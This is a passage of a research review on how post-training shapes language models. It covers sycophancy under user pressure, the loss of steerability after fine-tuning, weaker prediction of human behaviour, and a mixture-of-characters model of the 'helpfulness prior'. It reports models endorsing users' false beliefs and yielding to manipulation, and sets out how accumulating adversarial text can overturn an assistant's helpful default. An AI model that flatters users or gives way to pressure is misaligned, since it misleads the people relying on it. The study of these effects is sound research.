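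The headline result is that models approved 49% more often than people, which could be a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If people approve 40% of the time, the first would bring the rate to about 60% and the second to 89%. The figures for the three sets average about 49, and the last two are approval rates rather than comparisons with people, so the headline may be a difference in percentage points that counts human approval as zero in those two sets. On either reading, the models approve much more than people do. But the Reddit comparison uses a strict standard, because the researchers selected posts that strangers had already condemned. A user's friends might also have been kinder than those strangers.

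Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments in which 2,405 people received either sycophantic or non-sycophantic answers about a conflict. Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the same model again. This supports the first step of the standard explanation, that people reward agreement. Because participants were judging advice addressed to them, the results are most relevant to signals like ChatGPT's thumbs-up. They don't show which training stage made the 11 models approve so often, because the study did not compare the models with their base versions.

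According to The Decoder, former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin claims that a developer deliberately trained sycophancy through RLHF after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personality. If so, some sycophancy is a product decision rather than an accident of noisy ratings.

### Other routes to sycophancy

Supervised fine-tuning can also increase sycophancy, even without a reward model. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five assistants on conversations rewritten in a warmer tone. They report that the warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher and endorsed users' false beliefs more often. Versions fine-tuned to sound cold did not lose accuracy in this way, so fine-tuning in general can't explain the errors. However, all five models had already been through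 post-training, so the warm fine-tuning may have strengthened a tendency learned in earlier preference training.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) avoid that problem for some of their models by starting from base models as well as instruction-tuned ones. They trained the models on about 20 examples in which a user correctly states the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant confirms it. When tested on users who were wrong, the models confirmed the wrong answer 77.6% of the time on average, excluding runs in which the habit failed to appear. The test is also narrow, since a model could learn to say yes without learning anything about pleasing people. Still, this training involved no raters who preferred false answers, and none of the examples contained a false answer.

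Africa and Mani created these sycophantic models to study how they change under consistency training, a family of methods that train a model on its own answers, usually after selecting or revising them to make them consistent across attempts. Across five such methods, with five runs each, sycophancy rose by 19.8 percentage points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. They conclude that RLHF strongly protects a model against this kind of amplification.

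The result suggests the opposite of the standard explanation, but it is weak evidence. It comes from one pair of models, and Meta's post-training for Llama 3 combined SFT with DPO, so the protection could come from either. The score also measures change, so a small change could reflect a ceiling effect if the instruction-tuned model already confirmed nearly every wrong answer before consistency training.

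Another of their experiments fits the standard explanation better. They sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the one that an independent reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the model on those answers. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average increase was just 1.5 points. But it also fell in only 6 of 20 runs when they trained on a single unselected answer per prompt, so the reward model's effect is hard to separate from that of further fine-tuning.

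In *MTI*, Jeong (2026) asked ten small models for their opinions on debatable questions, such as whether people work better at home or in an office, and then argued with them for five turns. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B changed its position in 50% of the scenarios, while its base model never did. This difference could mean that post-training creates the habit of agreeing with the user.

Jeong argues that this happens because the base model lacks the "social-cooperative framing" in which changing one's mind would make sense, not because it is firm. A model must take part in an argument before it can give way, and a base model that only continues text may never take part. The scoring is another reason for doubt. A script identified each model's position by looking for phrases such as "I believe", so text without a clear position could count as a position that never changed. The same base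 model also performed poorly on Jeong's complicated tasks, which suggests that it was struggling with the format in general.

This helps to reconcile Jeong's result with that of Perez and colleagues, whose models matched the user's views without any RLHF. A text predictor naturally predicts that the next speaker will share the views in a biography. Holding a position over several turns and then abandoning it requires a consistent speaker, which post-training supplies. But post-training doesn't determine how that speaker behaves. Among the nine post-trained models in Jeong's study, the share of changed positions ranged from 0% for Qwen3, EXAONE 3.5 and Phi-4-mini to 100% for Gemma 2.

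### When current models give way

Two studies from October 2026 examine this kind of pushback more closely and show when the habit appears. Neither includes base models, so they can't show where the habit came from.

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 200 questions, then had a scripted user insist on a particular answer for three turns. Where a question had a correct answer, the user always pushed a wrong one. The researchers repeated every question under 13 conditions. In one, the user only repeated the claim, and in the others the user added an emotional message or a fallacious argument, such as an appeal to authority. The models ran with extended reasoning switched off. Two other models judged the replies, and the majority verdict of three human annotators matched the judges' shared verdict in 118 of 120 sampled cases.

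The table shows how often the models had adopted the user's answer by the final turn. It excludes conversations in which the model gave that answer before any pressure.

| Kind of question | What the model needs to check the claim | Adopted the user's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Common and clinical facts | One lookup | 1.3% |
| Shallow logic puzzles | One clue | 6.4% |
| Deep logic puzzles | Several clues combined | 29.7% |
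| Quantities nobody can know | No check possible | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | No check possible | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | No check possible | 77.0% |

The puzzles give the cleanest comparison because each shallow question had a matching deep question about the same puzzle, with the same clues. The researchers used a solver to find the smallest number of clues needed to rule out the user's answer. All eight models accepted the user's answer more often on the deep questions. When ruling it out took 12 or 16 clues, the models accepted it 48.0% of the time.

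Yang and colleagues then separated yielding on puzzles a model could solve from yielding on puzzles it could not. They used the model's first answers to each puzzle in other conversations to estimate whether it could solve that puzzle without pressure. Models gave way in 3.5% of conversations about deep puzzles they could reliably solve, and in 35.5% of conversations about deep puzzles they could not. Most of the yielding that a single sycophancy score would count therefore came from models that had no sound answer and followed a user who sounded certain. This is still a fault, since the model could have replied that it was unable to check, but it differs from abandoning a correct answer it could reliably reach in order to please the user.

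More reasoning stopped the two models that the researchers tested from adopting wrong answers under pressure. With reasoning at its maximum, and before any pressure, Claude Sonnet 5 solved every deep puzzle it completed and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 98.1%. Under pressure, neither model adopted a wrong answer to any puzzle or system of equations. Claude's results exclude some of the largest problems, where its replies exceeded the length limit.

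The user's method of persuasion made little difference. Plain repetition succeeded in 15.0% of conversations, emotional messages in 13.2% and fallacious arguments in 12.9%. Of the final adoptions, 84.0% first appeared right after the user's first attempt.

On questions whose answers could not be checked, the models differed widely in how often they agreed with the user. Grok 4.3 endorsed the user's side of a contested policy in 0.4% of conversations, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 51.4%. On personal choices, the rates ranged from 38.6% for Grok 4.3 to 99.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower rates on policy and unknowable quantities to trained "guardrails", meaning rules, such as political neutrality, that agreeing with the user would break. This is plausible, but they infer the rules from the kind of question and did not examine any training data.

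They also calculate that the kind of question matters 3.5 times as much as the choice of model. This ratio depends on the mix of questions, and would be much lower for a benchmark limited to contested policies than for one that includes both basic facts and personal choices.

### Corrections and manipulation

A model that never gave way to users would score perfectly on the factual questions in Yang and colleagues' study, but users could not correct its mistakes. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, therefore also tested what models do when the user is right. For each of seven models, they selected up to 150 questions that it consistently answered correctly and up to 150 that it consistently answered wrongly. A simulated user then pushed a wrong answer on the questions the model had answered correctly and the correct answer on those it had answered wrongly,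 using the same wording in both cases.

They measured how well a model tells the two situations apart with a statistic from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The sensitivity index d′ = z(H) − z(F) measures how well a model distinguishes users who are right from users who are wrong. H is how often the model gives way when the user is right, F is how often it gives way when the user is wrong, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that gives way to 80% of right users and 20% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1.7. A model that gives way to 95% of right users and 85% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 0.6, even though it accepts more valid corrections.

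| Model | Gave way when the user was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro | At most 25% | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Ministral 3 (3B, 8B and 14B) | 53 to 81% | Below 0.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55 to 97% | Below 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96 to 100% | Too close to the ceiling to estimate |

The ranges cover pressure from plain disagreement, claimed expertise, repetition and a cited textbook. Only the two GPT-6 models yielded much more readily to valid corrections than to manipulation. The other five accepted at least 79% of valid corrections but also often gave in when the user was wrong. Llama changed only 4% of its correct answers when given a neutral request to double-check, so the user's pressure, rather than a second look at the question, explains why it gave in almost every time.

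Five of the seven models gave way more often when the user cited a textbook than when the user simply disagreed. Citing a textbook also made DeepSeek and the three Ministral models worse at telling right users from wrong ones, even though the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. A model that recognised the real titles could have used them to do better. Stronger wording clearly increased giving way only in Ministral 14B, and it made the GPT-6 models less likely to give way.

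Llama's rate of at least 96% is hard to reconcile with the 1.3% that Yang and colleagues found for facts. The studies tested different models, and Basta and colleagues used harder questions, in fields such as law and graduate-level science. The wording may also matter. In most of Basta and colleagues' conditions, the user said "Please change your answer to" followed by the answer, while Yang and colleagues' user asked whether the model was sure. A model can follow an instruction to change its answer without being persuaded, so some of the concessions may reflect obedience. The d′ values also need care, because the right and wrong answers come from different questions. A model may concede more often when it is wrong because it was already less certain of those answers.

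Whether a model gave in to users on answers did not predict whether it would give in on actions. Basta and colleagues also had the models act as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Five models, including Llama and DeepSeek, never broke this rule under pressure. In this test, the models could see from the system whether verification had succeeded.

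### When agreement fails the user

Reducing agreement does not by itself make a model more helpful, because it can also make the model reject valid corrections. Basta and colleagues told three models to change an answer only if the change survived a fresh check. When users claimed expertise, Llama gave in to wrong users 11% of the time, down from 97%, but it also accepted only 38% of valid corrections, down from 99%. GPT-6 Luna also gave way less often to both wrong and correct users, and it got no better at telling them apart.

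It is hardest to judge whether a model has helped when there is no correct answer. The personal choices in the study by Yang and colleagues concerned mental health and wellbeing, and endorsing one isn't necessarily wrong, since the decision is the user's. But in 303 conversations a model offered crisis resources, and in 53 of those it also endorsed the choice the user was pressing for. An agreement score counts an endorsement the same way whether the choice is harmless or the model has just responded as if the user were in danger.

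The experiments by Cheng and colleagues come closest to measuring how agreement affects users. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model over eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became 25% more convinced that they had been right. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had used the non-sycophantic version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had used the sycophantic one. Changing the tone from warm to neutral made no significant difference to how participants judged their own conduct, so the harm came from the content of the model's replies.

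The participants were all in the United States, and a letter written straight after an experiment is limited evidence of how someone will treat a friend or partner later. There was also no neutral condition, because people often read a neutral answer as approval. But the same participants who became less willing to make amends rated the sycophantic answers higher, and often described the models as objective or fair. To reward help instead of agreement, a developer would need to know how things turned out for the user after the conversation, which a thumbs-up doesn't record.

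## Default opinions and the loss of alternatives

Sycophancy is a response to a view the user has expressed. Many prompts express no view, such as a question about whether to plan a trip in detail or keep it flexible. A model's default behaviour is how it responds to these prompts. A strong default does little harm if the user can override it by telling the model to take the other side. Steerability is how reliably the model follows such instructions. A model can lean heavily one way by default and remain fully steerable, so its default opinions don't show whether it has lost the alternatives.

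In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models toward one side of a disagreement and tested for two effects during training. They looked for default collapse, where a model's answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one view, and steerability loss, where instructions to take a different view stop working. Because the researchers controlled the training, they could attribute any change to it.

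### Training toward one side

The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. Each question offers two reasonable actions that represent opposite ends, or poles, of one of six dimensions. The social psychologist Geert Hofstede developed these dimensions to describe differences between national cultures.

| Dimension | Low pole | High pole |
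|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Give everyone an equal say and question authority | Accept hierarchy and defer to leaders |
| Individualism | Put loyalty to the group first | Put personal choice and goals first |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Tolerate ambiguity and stay flexible | Seek structure and predictability |
| Achievement | Value cooperation, care and quality of life | Value competition, status and material success |
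| Long-term orientation | Favour past and present commitments | Persist and save for future benefits |
| Indulgence | Restrain enjoyment according to social norms | Allow people to enjoy life freely |

For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of the model toward the low pole and another toward the high pole, for a total of 12 runs. Each run made three passes through 219 to 254 questions, with every question in both answer orders. They held out all questions about work and family, and a third of the questions on each of the other five topics, for testing.

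They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO (which needs no reward model) to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1. GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished assistant with extensive post-training, so the experiment added more.

The researchers tested the default by asking each question without naming a view. They tested steerability by describing one pole as a principle that the model had to follow "without exception", and then doing the same with the other. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions, so a model that gives the same answer whatever the instruction scores zero on steerability.

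### A default that instructions no longer move

SFT produced both effects in all three model families. The table gives averages over Llama's 12 runs. The written answers are on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The last column shows a later repair, described below.

| Measure | Before training | After SFT | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the trained pole by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
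| Followed instructions toward both poles | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognised which option fitted each pole | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Written answers: default lean toward the trained pole | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Written answers: compliance with instructions | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The starting defaults of 50% and 4.00 are artefacts of averaging over runs that trained the model toward opposite poles. The untrained Llama leaned one way on five of the six dimensions, and on those five, steerability fell faster when training went against the original lean.

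The effects carried over almost completely to topics outside the training. On both work and family questions, the final Llama models chose the trained pole 99% of the time and were steerable on about 1% of questions. The training contained no questions on either topic, so the models had evidently learned to favour a general value. Steerability also fell quickly, from 88% to 27% in the first 48 of roughly 1,400 training steps.

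Written answers changed less. The researchers removed the two options, asked the model to explain its view in a few sentences, and had another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rate the position it took. By default, Llama's answers moved about 70% of the way from neutral to the extreme, although its training used only choices between two options. When it was told to argue for the opposing pole, its score fell from 6.28 before training to 5.12 after, still on the requested side of neutral. The near-total loss of steerability therefore applies to choosing between options, since the model could usually still argue the other side in writing, though less strongly.

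A model trained with DPO can have a strong default and remain steerable. Beta again stands for how hard the training pushes. At all four values of beta tested on GPT-4.1 mini, the trained pole became the default on nearly every question. At the lowest value, 0.5, the model remained steerable by instruction on more than 80% of questions, but at the highest, 20, that fell below 25%. A developer who looked only at default answers would have missed this difference.

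A default opinion can therefore become so fixed that instructions no longer change it, even without RLHF. The SFT runs for Llama and Gemma complicate the comparison between methods, because their training objective depended only on the relative probability of the two answers, so it directly lowered the probability of the opposing answer, much as preference training does. But GPT-4.1 mini showed the same pattern after ordinary SFT through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

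### RLHF at rising pressure

For RLHF, Dierking and colleagues trained a reward model for each pole, then trained Llama against it at eight values of beta. The table shows how often the finished models chose the trained pole by default.

| Beta | All 12 runs | Runs with a reliable reading | Number of reliable runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51.5% | 44.7% | 4 |
| 10 | 56.7% | 1.3% | 1 |
| 20 | 68.5% | 97.9% | 2 |
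| 50 | 90.1% | 97.4% | 6 |
| 100 | 91.2% | 99.5% | 4 |
| 200 | 95.9% | 98.6% | 3 |
| 500 | 86.0% | 98.7% | 6 |
| 1,000 | 91.7% | 99.4% | 6 |

The middle columns differ because of how the researchers read the answers. During training, the model compared two full sentences, but in the test it had to reply with the letter A or B. Many RLHF models put most of their probability on something other than those two letters. A reading counts as reliable here if the two letters kept at least half of the probability. From beta 50 upwards, the reliable runs chose the trained pole 97 to 99% of the time, but never more than half of the runs were reliable. Across all 12 runs, the figure was 86 to 96%.

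At a beta of 20 or below, the reward was often too weak to reverse Llama's original leaning. At beta 10, for instance, both power-distance runs ended at the low pole, including the one trained toward the high pole. The written defaults rose more smoothly, from 4.42 at beta 5 to 5.50 at beta 50 and 6.16 at beta 1,000.

Steerability followed beta less closely. In the multiple-choice test, it fell during training at every beta, and faster at higher ones. In written answers, the loss depended on the length of training, and the models with the weakest push towards reward were among the least steerable, scoring 4.31 at beta 10 compared with 5.38 at beta 1,000. This is odd because a low beta should keep a model close to its starting point. A likely reason is that the penalty in these runs covered only the split between the two answers, whereas a standard RLHF penalty covers everything the model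 might write. Nothing in the objective stopped the rest of the model's behaviour from drifting, and it did drift: at betas of 10, 500 and 1,000, the judge rejected about a third of the written answers as malformed. Some of the lost steerability may therefore come from general damage to the model, so these runs are a poor guide to how much steerability a model would lose in a carefully run RLHF process.

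The researchers also trained reward models on raters who disagreed. With a 75/25 split, the reward models still scored the majority's option higher on most questions, and at beta 1,000 the model chose it by default 93% of the time, as often as with unanimous raters. With a 55/45 split, the two options' scores typically differed by 0.01 points or less, but the majority's option still became the default on 70% of questions at beta 1,000, as the amplification formula would predict for optimization that strong.

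### "Can't" and "won't"

A model might ignore an instruction because it can't tell which answer fits the requested view, or because it can tell and gives its usual answer anyway. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. To distinguish the two, they showed the model the same question and principle but asked only which option matched the principle. If the model matched the options correctly for both poles but didn't follow both instructions, they counted a "won't" failure. If it failed at both tasks, they counted a "can't" failure.

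Most failures were of the "can't" kind, and a smaller group were of the "won't" kind. In Llama, recognition fell from 76% to 11%, about as fast as steerability, and the model rarely followed the instructions on questions where recognition failed.

The word "can't" may be too strong, though. A model that has learned to pick the trained pole whenever it is given two options will fail the recognition test even if it retains information about the other pole. Llama's written answers suggest that it retained more than the test detected, since it could still argue for views whose matching option it no longer picked.

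A second experiment also weakens the link between recognition and steerability. The researchers repeated the SFT runs on 719 political questions from Pew surveys, on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans took opposite sides. Before training, Llama already gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the test questions. It was steerable on 46% but passed the recognition test on only 13%, so on at least a third of the questions it followed both views without passing that test. Training toward one group then lowered steerability to 31% while recognition rose to 33%. If the model had lost steerability simply because it failed to recognise the other view, recognition should have fallen too.

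The more useful finding is that further training can restore steerability while mostly keeping the trained default. Starting from the final SFT models, the researchers trained Llama only to say which option matched a given principle, for both poles, and never to act on the principle. Steerability on the CDEval questions returned to 95%, and the default stayed at the trained pole on 90% of questions. The default held less well in two of the 12 runs, falling to 74% in the run toward high achievement and to 35% in the run toward low long-term orientation. In the political survey, the same training raised steerability to 66%, well above where it had started.

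The recovery was so fast that SFT is unlikely to have erased the opposing view. It is less certain why the repair works. The researchers point out that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, and the model may have learned more generally to pay attention to the principle in the prompt. The distinction hardly matters to a developer, because in either case a small amount of extra training restored the alternatives while keeping the default.

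### Does this happen in released models?

Dierking and colleagues trained a model on a few hundred questions that all favour hierarchy. They say this setup does not represent deployed models, whose training combines many objectives and values. They also ran each configuration only once. All their tests give an instruction and take the answer in a single turn, so the results don't show whether an assigned view fades over a long conversation.

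Some evidence points to a milder loss in released models. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. It tested steerability more through examples than through instructions. For instance, a model might see one person's answers to several survey questions and then have to predict that person's next answer. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On standard tests of ability, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The tuned models could still learn from examples that only identified a familiar task, but they did worse when the examples called for an answer they wouldn't otherwise have given.

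These comparisons include no intermediate checkpoints, so they don't show whether SFT or preference training caused the loss. Other evidence suggests that the training method matters less than the content of the training data. Sorensen and colleagues also fine-tuned the base models on a collection of tasks that each have many valid answers, using a method close to ordinary SFT. On multiple-choice tasks from sources not used in that training, the resulting models matched the accuracy of the base models in 10 of 15 comparisons, beat it in 3 and fell short in 2. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where Does Output Diversity Collapse in Post-Training?*, compared two versions of Olmo 3 that went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in the same order but with different data, and found that the two lost different amounts of variety in their answers.

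A developer could also protect the alternatives during RLHF itself. Dierking and colleagues propose adding a second penalty to the usual objective:

expected reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model) − (1/η) × KL(mix of views ‖ target mix)

The developer chooses the target mix, for example an even split between two poles, and a smaller η enforces it more strictly. In theory, the extra term changes only how often each view appears, and the model's preferences among answers that express the same view stay as RLHF would have left them. If η is fixed, no view in the target mix can vanish, however large beta becomes.

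The researchers tried an approximate version on two pairs of dimensions. In one run, they rewarded competitive achievement while setting a divided target for power distance. The default for achievement rose from 43% to 97%, and the distance between the model's views on power distance and the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other run, the distance fell by a smaller proportion, from 1.12 to 0.67. They did not test whether the models also stayed steerable.

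### Predicting what people do

If post-training narrows the range of behaviour a model treats as likely, it should also make the model worse at predicting people, whose behaviour varies a great deal. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested this in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, using 120 pairs of open models. Each pair had a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer.

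The main data were 10,050 choices people made in multi-round games. The players split money, decided whether to trust a seller, haggled over a price, or played one of two classic games of cooperation and coordination. The researchers gave each model the rules and the history of the game up to a choice, and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. They compared models in pairs and counted the one whose probabilities correlated more closely with people's choices as better. They then ran the same comparison on single-round games and on choices between two lotteries.

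| Task | Base model predicted better | Post-trained model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the four repeated games together, base models won 213 comparisons to 22. These counts leave out pairs in which either model often failed to produce a valid choice or in which both predicted poorly. With every pair included, base models still won 380 to 100. They won about five times as often as post-trained models when both received plain text, and also when both received the chat format that only the post-trained model had been trained on, so the prompt format doesn't explain the result.

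Post-trained models predicted people's choices better than base models in one-shot games and lotteries, and in the first round of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. From the second round onwards, base models did better, winning by 82 to 4 in bargaining. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart argue that post-training teaches a model how people ought to behave, because raters approve of fair and sensible conduct. This helps where people behave much as theory recommends. In the one-shot games, people's choices tracked the Nash equilibrium, the outcome at which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The post-trained models' predictions were closer to it than the base models' were. Over several rounds, people retaliate, bluff and hold grudges, and the same training makes the predictions worse.

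Another possible explanation fits the work of Sorensen and colleagues. From the second round on, the prompt usually contains the player's own earlier choices. If post-training makes a model worse at adapting to examples of one person's behaviour, base models would start to outperform post-trained ones at this point, regardless of what the raters thought of retaliation. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the player's history and departures from theory first appear in the same round.

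Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) covered a much wider range of behaviour in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each transcript records one person's whole session. They measured the probability that Qwen, Llama and Olmo models gave to each response the person made.

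Base models predicted people better than the models derived from them in almost every direct comparison, but the differences were small. Instruction tuning reduced predictive accuracy by 0.11 on a scale (Cohen's d) where 0.2 conventionally counts as a small effect, training for step-by-step reasoning by 0.14, and adding vision by 0.07. The loss from instruction tuning grew across generations of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models got better at the task. The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. In the reasoning experiments, people make systematic errors that developers train models to avoid.

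Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models named the most likely response less often than base models did. Overconfidence alone would not have lowered that rate. Telling the model about the participant's age, nationality, education and so on made almost no difference to base or post-trained models.

Binz and colleagues found that post-training made predictions worse in every area they examined, including risky choice, but post-trained models did better on the lotteries of Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart. The lottery test gave the model one problem at a time and compared its prediction with the share of people who chose each option. In Psych-201, which Binz and colleagues used, the model is given one person's previous choices and has to predict what that person does next. One would expect these results if post-training mainly weakens a model's use of an individual's history, though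 the studies also measured success differently.

Post-training can also improve prediction when it is designed to. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier collection of such transcripts, predicted behaviour in new experiments better than its starting model by 0.28. This gain was twice as large as the loss from reasoning training.

How one asks for the prediction matters too. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested in *SimBench* how well 45 models could predict the way groups of people divide on a question. They read the base models' answers from the probabilities of the options, as the other two studies did, but asked instruction-tuned models to write out percentages. On a scale where 0 is no better than treating all options as equally likely and 100 is perfect, the base version of Qwen2.5 72B scored 13 and the instruction-tuned version scored 28. In contrast, Binz and colleagues found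 that the same base model was the best predictor of individual responses. Instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them on questions that divide people, but it generally helped overall in models with more than 10 billion parameters. A post-trained model can apparently describe a range of human opinion even when its own choices no longer reflect that range.

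## What the helpfulness prior claims

The helpfulness prior is the hypothesis that a post-trained model has a strong default tendency to act as a helpful assistant and falls back on it when the context allows. The boldest version adds that this default appears under pressure, meaning when anything in the situation makes the default disadvantageous or challenges it. Whether a default survives an instruction depends on how the developer trained the model.

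The phrase "helpfulness prior" has no settled definition, and researchers use similar phrases for different things. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, define an "alignment prior" as a property of the base model. *M-CARE* (2026) uses "cooperative prior" for the habit of cooperating in games. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, write that models "typically default to a helpful Assistant identity", which could describe how often models act helpfully or explain why they do.

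### Three readings

On the most modest reading, the helpfulness prior means that a model behaves helpfully most of the time when the prompt names no role, view or goal. This is true of current assistants and easy to check, but it explains little. A model with one fixed habit and a model that could play many characters would both pass this test, and passing it would not predict how either behaves when the prompt does name a role, view or goal.

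A more informative reading is that the model can simulate many characters and the helpful one starts with most of the probability. Context then shifts the probabilities. If this is right, helpfulness should fade as evidence for another character builds up, and a model that starts with a higher probability on the helpful character should need more evidence before it changes.

The boldest reading of the helpfulness prior is that something draws the model back to helpfulness when instructions conflict or the stakes rise, even after the context has made another character more likely.

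| Reading | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Mostly helpful answers to neutral prompts | Frequent unhelpful answers to neutral prompts |
| Starting weight | Helpfulness falls as evidence for another character accumulates, and recovers when the evidence reverses | Behaviour that doesn't depend on how much evidence the context contains |
| Return | Helpfulness rises with conflict or stakes by more than the content of the messages explains | Helpfulness that stays level or falls as conflict or stakes rise |

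Starting weight and return are hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose a model has been playing a rude shopkeeper for ten messages, and the user then mentions having chest pains. If the model drops the role and gives medical advice, that looks like a return to helpfulness, but the starting-weight reading predicts the same answer, because the message is strong evidence that the conversation now calls for an assistant. A cleaner test would put the emergency inside the story, for example by having a customer collapse in the shop, and check whether the model still leaves the role.

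The word "helpful" is also ambiguous when a company's standing instructions conflict with a user's request, because the model helps someone whichever it follows. Experimenters who decide afterwards which choice counted as helpful can make almost any result fit the hypothesis, so they have to specify in advance whom the model should help.

### A mixture of characters

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, provide the mathematics for the starting-weight reading. They write the probability that a model gives to any text as a weighted sum of two components:

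P(text) = α × P(text, rival) + (1 − α) × P(text, helpful)

In their paper the components are a badly behaved and a well-behaved one, because they wanted to know whether an adversarial user could always bring out the bad one. The algebra is the same for a helpful character and any rival. The rival's weight before any text arrives is α. Once there is some text, Bayes' rule changes the weights, and the change takes a simple form in log odds:

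log odds after the context = starting log odds + evidence in the context

The odds are the helpful character's weight divided by the rival's. The evidence is the logarithm of the ratio of the context's probability under the helpful character to its probability under the rival. It is negative when the context is more probable under the rival.

Suppose the helpful character starts at 99 to 1 and each message favours the rival by a factor of 2.

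| Messages so far | Odds, helpful to rival | Weight on the helpful character |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 3 | 99 to 8 | 93% |
| 6 | 99 to 64 | 61% |
| 7 | 99 to 128 | 44% |
| 10 | 99 to 1,024 | 9% |

The rival leads after seven messages. Raising the starting odds about a hundredfold, to 9,999 to 1, delays the change only until the fourteenth message. Wolf and colleagues prove more generally that the amount of text needed to bring out the rival grows with the logarithm of 1/α and shrinks as the two characters become easier to tell apart. A strong default is therefore easier to overturn than its odds suggest, and enough text will overturn it as long as α is above zero.

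The example leaves out the model's own replies, which are also part of the context. Early in a conversation the helpful character writes nearly all of them, and Wolf and colleagues show that this slows the rival's rise. If each reply favours the helpful character by a factor of 1.5, the rival first becomes the more probable of the two at the user's fifteenth message instead of the seventh. From then on the rival writes more and more of the replies, which raise its probability further. The mixture model therefore predicts a long stable stretch followed by a fairly quick change.

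Wolf and colleagues also tried to estimate these quantities for a real model, the chat version of Llama 2 13B. They fine-tuned a copy to show the opposite of agreeableness and used it as a stand-in for the rival. According to their fitted curve, about three sentences of the copy's text were enough to cancel the chat model's starting preference. In the base model, each sentence carried only about a fifth as much evidence. They conjecture that RLHF may make an unwanted character less likely at the start but make its text more distinctive, so the model shifts faster once such text appears. The estimates depend on the stand-in because nobody knows how to extract the true components from a model.

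The mixture assumption is also difficult to test. Any distribution can be split into two components in endless ways, so no data could contradict the equation alone. To test the assumption, a researcher would have to specify the characters in advance, measure how far each cue shifts the odds by itself, and check whether the shifts add up when several cues appear together.

Real messages also don't carry equal evidence. In the pushback experiments by Yang and colleagues, most concessions came right after the user's first attempt. Repeating a message evidently adds much less evidence than sending it the first time, so the seven messages in the example are only an illustration and don't predict how many a real conversation would take.

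### Which kinds of pressure favour the default

According to the mixture model, the starting weight decides the outcome when the context provides little evidence or when strong cues cancel out. If one instruction favours a rival by a factor of 50 and another favours the helpful character by the same factor, the odds return to 99 to 1. A long context that points steadily towards the rival overcomes the default.

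Whether helpfulness "surfaces under pressure" therefore depends on the kind of pressure. Contradictory instructions should reveal it, while persistent pressure in one direction should suppress it. Higher stakes should matter only if they make one character more likely to be the speaker, as the chest pains did.

Helpful behaviour under conflicting instructions is weak evidence for the return reading, since a heavy starting weight already predicts it. An experiment would support a separate pull towards helpfulness only if it found more helpful behaviour than the starting weight and the cues can together explain.

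### Two meanings of "prior"

The word "prior" has another use in this field. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) draw on a result by Korbak and colleagues that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approximates a Bayesian update. In that update, the pretrained model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the finished assistant is the posterior. In the phrase "helpfulness prior", the prior is instead the finished assistant's default before a conversation has supplied any evidence.

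The two uses fit together, because the output of training is the starting point for every conversation. If the helpful character's answers earn a fixed amount more reward than the rival's, the RLHF formula from the first section and the mixture equation combine into one:

log odds in a conversation = starting model's log odds + β × reward gap + evidence in the context

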